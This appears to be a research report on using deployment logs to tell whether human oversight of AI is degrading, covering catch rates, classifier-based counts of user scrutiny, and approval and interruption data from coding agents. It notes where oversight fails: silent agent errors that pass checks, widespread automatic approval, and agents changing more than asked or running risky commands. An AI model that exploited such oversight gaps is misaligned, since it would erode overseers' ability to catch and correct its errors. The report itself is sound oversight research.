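# Using deployment logs to measure whether human oversight is degrading

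## What oversight quality means and what deployment logs record

A deployment log is a provider's or employer's record of how people actually use an AI system. It includes the messages people send, the actions the system takes on their behalf, the approvals they give or refuse, and when each of these happened. AI systems make mistakes, and much of the protection against those mistakes depends on users noticing bad outputs and doing something about them. Deployment logs contain some evidence of users doing this, which may make it possible to measure whether they are getting worse at it.

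Suppose the provider of a chat assistant counts the conversations in which users question an answer, for example by asking for the reasoning behind it or disputing a claim. The share falls from 20% one January to 14% the next, and someone at the company has to say whether human oversight got worse. Users may have stopped paying attention, the new model may make fewer mistakes, new customers may have brought tasks with little to dispute, or people may have started checking answers in another window. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides a real baseline for such a comparison. It measured how often users of Anthropic's assistant Claude showed behaviours of this kind during one week, with the stated aim of tracking how they change.

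### Ironies of automation and complacency

The concern that human oversight degrades is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where an automatic controller ran the process and a human operator watched it, ready to take over if it failed. Operators will not watch closely once the controller has worked acceptably for a long time. Their skills also decay without use, so they are out of practice when the plant behaves strangely and they have to take over. A classic way to enforce attention was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the point about skill to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none.

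Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested attention experimentally a decade after Bainbridge, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine alternated between low and high reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in all conditions. The lapse therefore depended on having other tasks to do, as people using AI at work normally have. It also set in within minutes, whereas skill declines over a much longer period. A falling count of user questions could reflect either inattention or lost skill.

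### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework separates monitoring, which is how a person notices a problem, from intervention, which is what the person then does about it. At its most demanding, its standard requires people to correct wrong outputs while trusting the system where it works well. On this approach, oversight quality is how well people notice and correct the AI errors that matter without taking too much time or raising too many false alarms.

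Two rates express most of this. The catch rate is the share of consequential AI errors that the person in charge notices and acts on. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person questions or rejects. Take a reviewer who sees 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain a consequential error:

| | Reviewer intervenes | Reviewer does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 30 caught errors | 20 missed errors |
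| Output is right | 95 false alarms | 855 correct acceptances |

The catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. A log would show 125 interventions, but not which were catches and which were false alarms.

The catch rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error and is of no use to anyone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat error detection as a problem for signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adopt the same theory for tests of how well job candidates check AI work. It separates sensitivity, i.e., how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, i.e., how readily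 the person objects at a given level of suspicion. If *H* is the catch rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *z* the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the usual formulas are

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold for objecting: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

They assume that a person's evidence of error follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

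For the reviewer in the table, *d′* is about 1.5 and *c* about 0.5. A colleague who catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 24% of correct outputs has the same *d′* of about 1.5, but a *c* just below zero. The colleague is no better at recognising errors but objects on weaker evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, uses signal detection because the common measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal such shifts in threshold. If a team's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, its members may have become worse at spotting errors or more reluctant to object. Training in the subject would help only with lost ability.

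### Looking active and missing errors

The amount of checking a person visibly does is a poor guide to the catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the code itself. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent error, one with no outward sign such as a failed test or a crash. The code passed the compulsory checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of 71 such tasks (91.5%), but fixed the error in 28 of the 71 (39%).

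The difference lay in what people checked. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people made only generic checks, either rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. In five others, they produced output that exposed the error but did not recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 failures, people who missed the error rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

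The study also had two rounds, and participants saw their results in between. They did extra checking on 91.7% of silent-error tasks in the first round and 91.4% in the second, but the share they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. An analyst who had only a count of checks would have reported no change. These were short exercises with planted errors, and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% catch rate doesn't estimate how many errors programmers catch at work. The gap between checking and catching is harder to attribute to the choice of tasks, because participants missed many errors even though they did extra checking on nearly all the tasks.

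### Three meanings of "degrading"

A claim that oversight is degrading can mean that the same people catch fewer errors than they used to, that the average catch rate across all users has fallen, or that more harmful errors get through in total. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the three quantities can move in different directions.

Bainbridge was concerned with individuals losing attention and skill. A change in the mix of users can also lower the average, even if no individual gets worse. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent errors, and those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57.1%. The groups were tiny (six and seven people), so these figures are only illustrative. At those rates, a product whose users are half beginners and half advanced would have an average catch rate of 37%. If beginners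 came to make up three quarters of the users, the average would drop to 27%, or to 32% if every user also improved by five percentage points. Shifts of this size can happen quickly. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the user base of its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February of that year.

The total number of missed errors depends on the catch rate, how often the AI is wrong and how much people use it. Suppose users encounter 50,000 consequential errors in a year and catch 37% of them, missing 31,500. The next year, a better model makes only 20,000 such errors and users catch 32%, so they miss 13,600, fewer than half as many despite the lower catch rate. If use of the better model then grows fivefold, they miss 68,000. Someone worried about professional skill would look at individual users, and someone designing training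 for new customers would look at the average. A regulator would presumably care most about the total and how bad each missed error was, and these measures are also closest to the standard of Gaube and colleagues.

The provider's figure in the opening case covers all conversations together, so it doesn't show how any individual changed from one year to the next. It also doesn't include the number of errors. The company would have to decide which kind of decline it is looking for before arguing about whether the drop from 20% to 14% is bad news.

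### What chat logs and agent logs contain

A chat log records the user's messages, the assistant's replies and the time of each. An analyst can use the text to identify users who ask for a source, dispute a claim, point out missing context or ask for a revision. The framework behind the AI Fluency Index lists 24 behaviours for working safely and effectively with AI, but Anthropic could observe only 11 of them in conversations. The other 13, such as considering the consequences of sharing AI-generated text, happen outside the chat.

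Agent logs are much richer because an agent works through tool calls, which are instructions to open a file, run a command or send a message. Each call leaves an entry in the log. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents that run in the cloud on GitHub, contains more than 28 million tool calls. Each session log has the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The dataset also links each session to its pull request (the code change the agent proposes) and to later events on that request.

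Logs from agents that work alongside a person also record what the person does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. The data include users' corrections and interruptions, and attribute each line of the code a developer finally saved to the human or the agent, which shows how much of the agent's work the developer kept. For Claude Code, Anthropic can also see whether a user approves actions one at a time or has switched on automatic approval, and how long the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts it.

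### What they leave out

Reading and thinking leave almost no trace. In the programming study, participants spent a larger share of their time without typing on the silent errors they fixed than on those they missed (62% against 43%), which would fit people reading the code or working through an awkward case. Dissanayake and colleagues had a record of every keystroke. An ordinary chat log would show only a gap between two messages, which can't be distinguished from a break.

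Deployment logs also omit checks that users make elsewhere. A user may compare an answer with what they already know, run the code on their own machine or show a draft to a colleague. Baumann and colleagues note that their time measures omit any coding a developer does before or after a session. Providers see even less when other companies build on their models through a programming interface. Anthropic cannot reliably group such a customer's requests into sessions, and an agent that appears to run alone may have a human reviewer later in the process. An employer can arguably see more of this checking, since it may hold review records and incident reports that the provider never receives, though only for its own staff.

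The most serious omission is whether the output was wrong. An agent log does contain some evidence of error, such as a failed test or a crash, but silent errors leave no such evidence. Without knowing which outputs were wrong, an analyst cannot fill in the rows of the two-by-two table, and ordinary measures become ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of all agent-written code survived into what developers saved. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, the figure was 65.0%. They note that the higher figure may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny by the user.

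Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A plausible explanation is that people stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But Anthropic had Claude judge from the sessions whether each task had succeeded, so a task with an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed would have been counted as a success.

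Analysts therefore use counts of events that the log does contain, such as questions, approvals or interruptions, as proxies for oversight quality. The provider's 20% and 14% are proxy values of this kind, and they are evidence about oversight only to the extent that users ask more questions when they catch more errors.

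## Counting questioning, fact-checking and iteration in conversations

A rate such as the provider's 20% or 14% depends on several decisions. An analyst samples conversations, screens out the trivial ones and defines each behaviour. There is usually too much text for people to read, so the analyst relies on a classifier, a model that labels whether a given behaviour occurs in a conversation. The rate is the number of positive labels divided by the number of eligible conversations, and someone has to decide which conversations are eligible. A change at any of these steps can change the rate even if users behave the same way.

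### The AI Fluency Index

For the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic sampled 9,830 conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, between 20 and 26 January 2026, each with several exchanges. A footnote in the report as first published wrongly gives the year as 2025. A screener removed greetings, single-word exchanges, test messages and pure chitchat, and a manual review of 200 removed chats indicated that such chats showed none of the behaviours.

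Anthropic concludes from the review that the screener did not affect the ranking of the behaviours. The screener did affect their rates, however. The reported rate of questioning the AI's reasoning is 15.8%, but if the screener had removed a fifth of all multi-turn chats, the rate across all of those chats would be 12.6%. A stricter or looser screener next year would raise or lower all the rates together.

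Each of the 11 observable behaviours had its own classifier, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4 and gave one yes-or-no verdict for the whole conversation. A user who asks for a source once therefore counts the same as a user who disputes every answer. The most common behaviour was iteration, which means building on or revising an earlier response instead of taking the first one and moving on. Behaviours that evaluate the output were much rarer:

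| Behaviour | All | With iteration | Without iteration | With artifact | Without artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 85.7% | – | – | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions reasoning | 15.8% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts | 8.7% | not given | not given | 5.5% | 9.2% |

An artifact here is something the AI produced in the conversation, such as an app, code, a document or an interactive tool.

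The sample is large enough that the sampling error on the 15.8% is only about 0.7 percentage points either way. Most rates varied by one to five points from day to day and by three points or less across six languages. Anthropic takes this stability as evidence of consistent habits. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes every day will also produce a stable rate. The report gives no error rates for the 11 classifiers.

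### Iteration and scrutiny can move in opposite directions

Users questioned the AI's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with iteration and 3.2% of those without. Anthropic notes that the relationship is a correlation, which could reflect a common factor such as task complexity rather than iteration making people more critical. It also advises users to treat a first response as a starting point.

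Some of the gap may come from conversation length, since conversations with iteration are presumably longer. If users question an answer in 5% of their replies, a conversation with three replies has a 14% chance of including at least one such reply, and a conversation with ten has a 40% chance. A user who disputes an answer is usually also building on an earlier exchange, so one message can trigger both classifiers.

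The artifact figures are a better test of whether iteration can stand in for scrutiny, and on this test it is a poor proxy. When the AI produced an artifact, iteration was 9.7 percentage points more common, but users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the AI's reasoning (3.1). All three of these gaps are too large to be sampling noise. A provider that tracked only iteration would conclude that people engage more closely with work that looks finished, even though they question it less in the conversation.

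Anthropic offers three explanations. Polished output may look as if it needs no further questions. Artifact conversations may involve tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing an interface. Or users may test the artifact elsewhere, for instance by running the code. Only the first would mean worse oversight, and the conversation data cannot distinguish it from the others.

The size of the artifact group also depends on how an artifact is defined. In the Fluency Index, 12.3% of conversations involved artifacts. The June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, found them in 93% of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). It defined an artifact as the primary output of a conversation, including an explanation given in the chat window. The June sample also covered Cowork, another Anthropic product, but the new definition must account for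 most of the difference, so treating the two figures as a trend would greatly overstate any change in how people use AI.

### Counting single replies

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted single replies instead of whole conversations. They used two public collections: ShareChat, which holds conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT and other assistants, and WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in. They joined each assistant answer to the user message that immediately followed it, which produced 489,283 labelled pairs from 98,007 conversations. A classifier then gave each pair one of four labels:

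- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, without offering a competing answer.
- **Challenging:** the user contests the answer, says it contains an error or proposes a specific correction. The user need not be right.
- **Accepting:** the user goes ahead without visibly checking or challenging.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer contains no checkable claim or recommendation, or the reply does not engage with it. A bare "ok" can fall here because it is too ambiguous to interpret.

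If a reply both asks for a source and asserts a correction, it counts as challenging. Checking and challenging together make up scrutiny.

About three quarters of the pairs (75.3%) qualified, and 28.7% of those contained scrutiny. As a share of all labelled pairs, scrutiny would be 21.6%. The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between datasets. Among qualifying pairs, the scrutiny rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, a gap of five points. Among all pairs, the gap would be nearly eight points (24.4% against 16.8%), because a smaller share of WildChat pairs qualified. A classifier that became stricter about which pairs qualify could therefore change the scrutiny rate, even if it sorted the remaining replies perfectly.

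Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. Biswas and Lin took the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges and called the top tenth by scrutiny rate "scrutiny-heavy". In these conversations, users checked or challenged the AI in roughly 70% or more of their qualifying replies. Of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 14.0% were scrutiny-heavy, compared with 12.4% of those seeking information but only 5.2% of those about writing.

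This unevenness makes a rate per reply sensitive to a few long arguments. Suppose nine conversations each contain two replies that accept the AI's answer, and a tenth contains 20 replies that challenge it. Scrutiny then occurs in 53% of replies but 10% of conversations. If the tenth conversation had ended after ten replies, the rate per reply would be 36%, while the rate per conversation would still be 10%. Replies in the same conversation also resemble one another, so half a million pairs provide much less information than half a million independent observations.

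Scrutiny also varies with what the assistant writes. The odds that a user challenged an answer rather than accepting it were about twice as high when the answer included a refusal, controlling for topic, length and model. Across ChatGPT versions in WildChat, the raw scrutiny rate ranged from 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for a late version of GPT-4o. These associations may not be causal, because users and tasks also differed. Still, a provider that releases a model with fewer refusals should probably expect fewer challenges, even if its users are no less vigilant.

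### What counts as fact-checking

Both schemes include a category that sounds like fact-checking, but they divide up users' replies differently. The Fluency Index report names each behaviour only briefly, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation:

| User's reply | Biswas and Lin | Nearest Fluency Index behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "What is your source for that?" | Checking | Checks facts |
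| "Why is that method better?" | Checking, if it asks for the grounds of the claim | Questions reasoning |
| "The leaflet gives a different dose." | Challenging | Checks facts, or questions reasoning |
| "You haven't allowed for my allergy." | Challenging | Identifies missing context |

The third reply probably comes from the most careful of the four users, who has compared the answer with an outside document. Under Biswas and Lin's scheme, the reply does not count as checking. If the leaflet had agreed with the answer, the user might have carried on without comment, and the label would have been "accepting".

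Anthropic's full labels are "checks facts and claims that matter" and "questions when AI reasoning doesn't hold up". Taken literally, they require the classifier to judge whether the claim mattered and whether the reasoning failed. If a model reasoned better, its users would then have fewer chances to be counted, even if they read every answer as sceptically as before. Biswas and Lin avoid this by counting a challenge whether or not it is correct. Their definition is easier to apply consistently, but it counts mistaken objections along with good ones.

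The 8.7% from Anthropic and the 28.7% from Biswas and Lin therefore measure different things. Combining the Fluency Index's three evaluative behaviours doesn't make the figures comparable either. Between 20.3% and 44.8% of its conversations contain at least one of the three, depending on how much they overlap, but Biswas and Lin's figure is a share of replies.

### Users who leave after the first answer

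Neither study counts people who read one answer, believe it and leave. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, and Biswas and Lin excluded every answer that had no reply. This omission is a problem for measuring declining oversight, because an inattentive user might well leave early.

Counting only multi-turn conversations can even reverse a trend. Suppose that users question an answer in 16 of 100 multi-turn conversations. A year later, 20 of the other 84 users leave after the first response. Their conversations drop out of the sample, and the rate rises from 16% to 20%, although nobody questions more and a fifth of users engage less. A provider can guard against this by publishing the number of single-answer conversations alongside the rate. It would not know whether those users were careless or satisfied, but it would see the group growing.

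Counting only conversations in which the user wants information would miss some factual claims worth checking. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi et al., 2025) examined 3,000 WildChat conversations and found such claims even where the main purpose was something else, such as creative writing. It extracted 121,905 factual claims from 7,587 messages, or about 16 per message, though not all were worth checking. A rate per reply is therefore a coarse measure, because a reply counts as scrutinised even if the user disputes one claim and overlooks 15 others.

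### How often the classifier is wrong

Biswas and Lin tested their classifier, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, against a human coder who could not see its labels. The coder reviewed 200 pairs that the classifier had labelled as checking and agreed with 89% of the labels. Agreement was 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. These figures estimate precision, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct. Because there was only one coder, the test could not measure how often two people applying the same definitions would agree.

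Biswas and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure recall, the share of true instances that the classifier finds. The lower precision of the accepting label suggests that the classifier could have missed enough scrutiny to matter. It labelled about 263,000 pairs as accepting. If 19% of those labels, or about 50,000, were wrong, and half of the mislabelled pairs were really checks or challenges, the classifier missed about 25,000 instances of scrutiny, compared with the roughly 106,000 it flagged.

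The true rate equals the observed rate times precision divided by recall. With an observed rate of 28.7% and precision of about 0.9, the true rate would be 26% if the classifier missed nothing and 32% if it missed a fifth of all scrutiny. The published figure could therefore be too high or too low.

A more useful correction starts from two other quantities. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of conversations without the behaviour that the classifier correctly labels as not having it. The observed rate mixes correct detections with false ones:

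observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when one language model marks another's answers, and the arithmetic is the same when a model labels user behaviour. The formula only works if sensitivity and specificity sum to more than one, meaning the classifier does better than guessing.

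Suppose a classifier for fact-checking has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and labels 9.0% of conversations positive. The formula gives a true rate of 0.06 / 0.77, or 7.8%. In every 1,000 conversations, 78 contain fact-checking, and the classifier finds 62 of them. It also flags 28 of the 922 that contain none, for a total of 90. Nearly a third of its positive labels are false, even though its specificity is high.

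If an update raises the specificity to 0.98 and nothing else changes, the false labels fall from 28 to 18 and the observed rate falls to 8.1%. A dashboard would show that fact-checking had dropped by a tenth, even though users' behavior had not changed.

For a behaviour this rare, specificity affects the observed rate far more than sensitivity does. Most conversations don't contain the behaviour, so one extra point of specificity lowers the observed rate by almost a full point, while one extra point of sensitivity raises it by less than a tenth of a point. Sensitivity matters more for iteration, because most conversations contain it. Classifier error also makes real changes look smaller, so a true fall of three points in the example would appear as a fall of 2.3.

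The same arithmetic gives some reason to trust the drop at the provider whose rate fell from 20% to 14%. If the true rate had stayed near 15%, specificity would have had to rise by about seven points. A small update to the classifier would be unlikely to raise it that much, but a new model or a reworded definition could.

### How many human labels a trend needs

The correction depends on knowing the classifier's error rates, which can only be learned by having people label some conversations by hand. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when the observed rate is 30%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 needs about 200 labelled examples to make the 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. In the fact-checking example, labelling 200 conversations with the behaviour and 200 without would give an estimated true rate of 7.8%, plus or minus about three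 points. Most changes that a provider might want to detect would fall within that range.

A larger random sample does better, but it may make the classifier unnecessary. If people labelled 2,500 randomly chosen conversations, about 195 would contain fact-checking, and their share of the sample would estimate the true rate to within about 1.1 percentage points. Using the same labels only to correct the classifier's count on 9,830 other conversations would be slightly less precise, at about 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, where none of the seven models they tested as judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human labels directly. On another benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

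Combining the two sources is better than choosing between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in labelled sample + λ × (classifier rate in large sample − classifier rate in labelled sample)

The weight λ is larger when the classifier agrees well with the human labels. In the running example, the method would narrow the uncertainty to about 0.8 points either way. In Fiedler's simulations, it also performed much better than the older correction when the classifier was poor. Even so, comparing two years, each with its own 2,500 labels, would leave an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, so a fall in fact-checking from 8% to 7% would remain doubtful after people had read 5,000 conversations.

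### Reusing old error rates

Labelling is expensive, so an analyst will want to measure the error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this is safe as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because the Rogan–Gladen estimate then remains unbiased even if the true rate changes. Precision, however, changes with the true rate. If true fact-checking halved in the example, the same classifier's precision would drop from 69% to 52% because there would be fewer true cases among its labels. An audit of precision alone, like that of Biswas and Lin, would therefore not carry over to a later year.

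If the classifier's error rates change, correcting with the old rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In the earlier example, an update raised specificity from 0.97 to 0.98, and the uncorrected rate fell from 9.0% to 8.1%. An analyst who put the 8.1% into the formula with last year's specificity would estimate a true rate of 6.6%, down from 7.8%, which enlarges the false decline from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points.

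Fiedler found a more dramatic case when comparing two language models on biology questions. One judge marked one model's answers far more accurately than the other's, with sensitivity and specificity summing to 1.38 for the first model and 1.09 for the second. Using the same error rates for both models could give a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The same algebra applies when comparing two periods whose conversations differ in how easy they are to label.

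### Separating a changed classifier from changed users

Anthropic's own series contains an example of the problem. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January edition of the Economic Index, tracks the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. That share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Between the last two measurements, Anthropic switched the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. A footnote discloses the switch and adds that the effects of such changes tend to be modest. The main text suggests that new product features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged more collaborative use.

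That may be right, but a seven-point fall is hard to interpret when the classifier and features are also new. Running both classifiers on the same November conversations would show how many of the seven points came from changing classifiers. The test takes little effort, and a provider should run it whenever it has to retire a classifier.

Anthropic compared the classifiers for that edition's new measures with a human researcher on a small set of chats in which users had sent feedback, and described the results as "directionally accurate". That is probably enough to show that software requests are more complex than household ones, but detecting a trend of one or two points requires much tighter control of classifier error.

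The first requirement is to use the same classifier model, instructions and settings in every period. Open-weight models make this easier, because the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it. Biswas and Lin fixed their model, prompt and settings, although their records don't include the software build that ran the model.

A fixed set of human-labelled examples can show whether the classifier has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers to set such a sample aside at the start and check the model's agreement with it after each update. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applies the idea continuously to monitor "judges", the models that score AI products. Because the examples and their human labels never change, any shift in the scores on them must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another and gave the monitor no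 information about the swap, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li made the scoring prompt stricter, which also shifted the product's scores, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs.

Li also tested the common practice of watching for drift by running an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. A company that checks its questioning rate on a dashboard every morning has the same problem.

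However, fixed examples cannot show that an unchanged classifier has become worse at classifying new conversations. Biswas and Lin's classifier, for example, received at most 5,000 characters of each assistant answer. If answers grow longer, more of the claims that users dispute will fall beyond that limit, and the classifier's error rates may change even though its scores on the old examples stay the same. New slang, features and kinds of task could have similar effects.

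A credible trend therefore needs both a frozen classifier and a fresh human-labelled sample from each period. The sample should include conversations that the classifier labelled negative, because recall can't be estimated without them. Biswas and Lin propose that at least two people label such cases independently, with extra attention to difficult ones such as corrections phrased as questions. Coders' standards can drift too, so it would be sensible to mix old and new conversations and not tell coders which year each came from.

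## Reading approvals and interruptions in agent logs

Counting how people supervise an agent mostly doesn't require a classifier, because the software records when someone using a coding agent approves a command, refuses one or stops the agent partway through. These counts avoid the labelling errors that affect counts of how often people question the AI in chats. But they don't show whether someone read the command carefully, or at all, before clicking.

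### What an agent log adds

In a permission prompt, the agent asks to take a particular action, which the user can approve or reject. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user can also interrupt the agent while it is working, even if it hasn't asked for anything.

Employers can collect these events for their own staff. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide, Claude Code can log the time of each permission decision, the tool involved, whether the action was accepted or rejected, and the source of the decision. The source matters because a saved setting or an automated script can accept an action that no person has seen, so counting every accepted action as an approval would credit users with decisions they never made. By default, the log leaves out the commands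 themselves, so an employer would know that someone approved a shell command but not what it did.

Many actions never reach a person for approval because users can choose "don't ask again" for a kind of command, write a rule that allows it, or switch prompts off altogether. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

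Such settings change what an approval rate measures. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and rejects three, so the approval rate is 97%. The developer then writes a rule that automatically allows 60 routine commands they had always approved. They now get 40 prompts a day and still reject the same three, so the approval rate falls to 92.5%. The developer would look stricter in the log, even though the same actions go ahead as before.

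Products also differ in what triggers an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code's default mode asked about actions one by one, while OpenAI's Codex could act freely inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) and asked only before acting outside it. Approval rates for the two products would therefore be calculated over different sets of actions.

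### Automatic approval and interruptions both rise with experience

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose. The study counted them per turn, which is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The rise in sessions without manual approval is therefore not enough on its own to show that people were giving up oversight.

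Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Surveys suggest that many developers work this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

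Anthropic concedes two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have approved every action only because they had not yet changed the settings.

A rough calculation suggests the move to automatic approval doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose the interruption rate within each kind of session stays constant, and only the share of sessions with automatic approval changes, from 20% to 40%. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in sessions with automatic approval and only 1% in the others, if both kinds have similar numbers of turns. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within at least one kind of session, because their tasks are harder or because they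 watch more closely. Anthropic could check this by publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session, which would also show whether the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt.

The interruption rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. A user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns steps in three times per hour of agent work. If turns lengthen to two minutes and the user interrupts 9% of them, the user steps in 2.7 times per hour, slightly less often than before.

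The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have supervised it differently from the start.

Baumann and colleagues found no comparable rise in an independent set of logs from open-source developers. Users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns, and the rate was stable over time. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because they tracked the rate over calendar time, and new users may have joined as others gained experience. Counting only interruptions would also miss more than nine-tenths of the visible objections in these logs. After about 46% of prompts, users pushed back once the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.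 A developer who waits for the agent to finish before objecting may be supervising it just as well as one who stops it midway.

### Why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
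| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

If experienced users are monitoring the agent, many of their interruptions should come from noticing a problem. The 32% category is the most likely to include these interruptions, but it combines corrections with context that the user had left out. Someone who interrupts to say which database to use may be making up for their own vague instructions. The other four reasons, which account for 36% of interruptions, have little to do with catching errors, although "excessive" might include an agent doing more than the user asked.

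Harder tasks could explain the 32% equally well, since they need more background and offer more chances to go wrong. Anthropic found that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. The default settings could also have contributed, because a new user can object to an action by rejecting the approval prompt, but someone who has switched prompts off has to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be objections that would previously have been logged as rejections. Counting rejections and interruptions together would remove this effect.

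The table can't be used to tell which explanation is right because it combines users at all levels of experience. It would be more useful to compare the reasons new and experienced users give on tasks of similar difficulty. Anthropic's interpretation would be much stronger if corrections made up most of the extra four percentage points, and weaker if most of the increase came from impatience with a slow agent.

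The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed gave reasons for intervening that sound more like catching errors. They intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), had changed more than they asked (51%), or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Respondents could pick several reasons, and the figures don't show how often each one occurred, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's shares.

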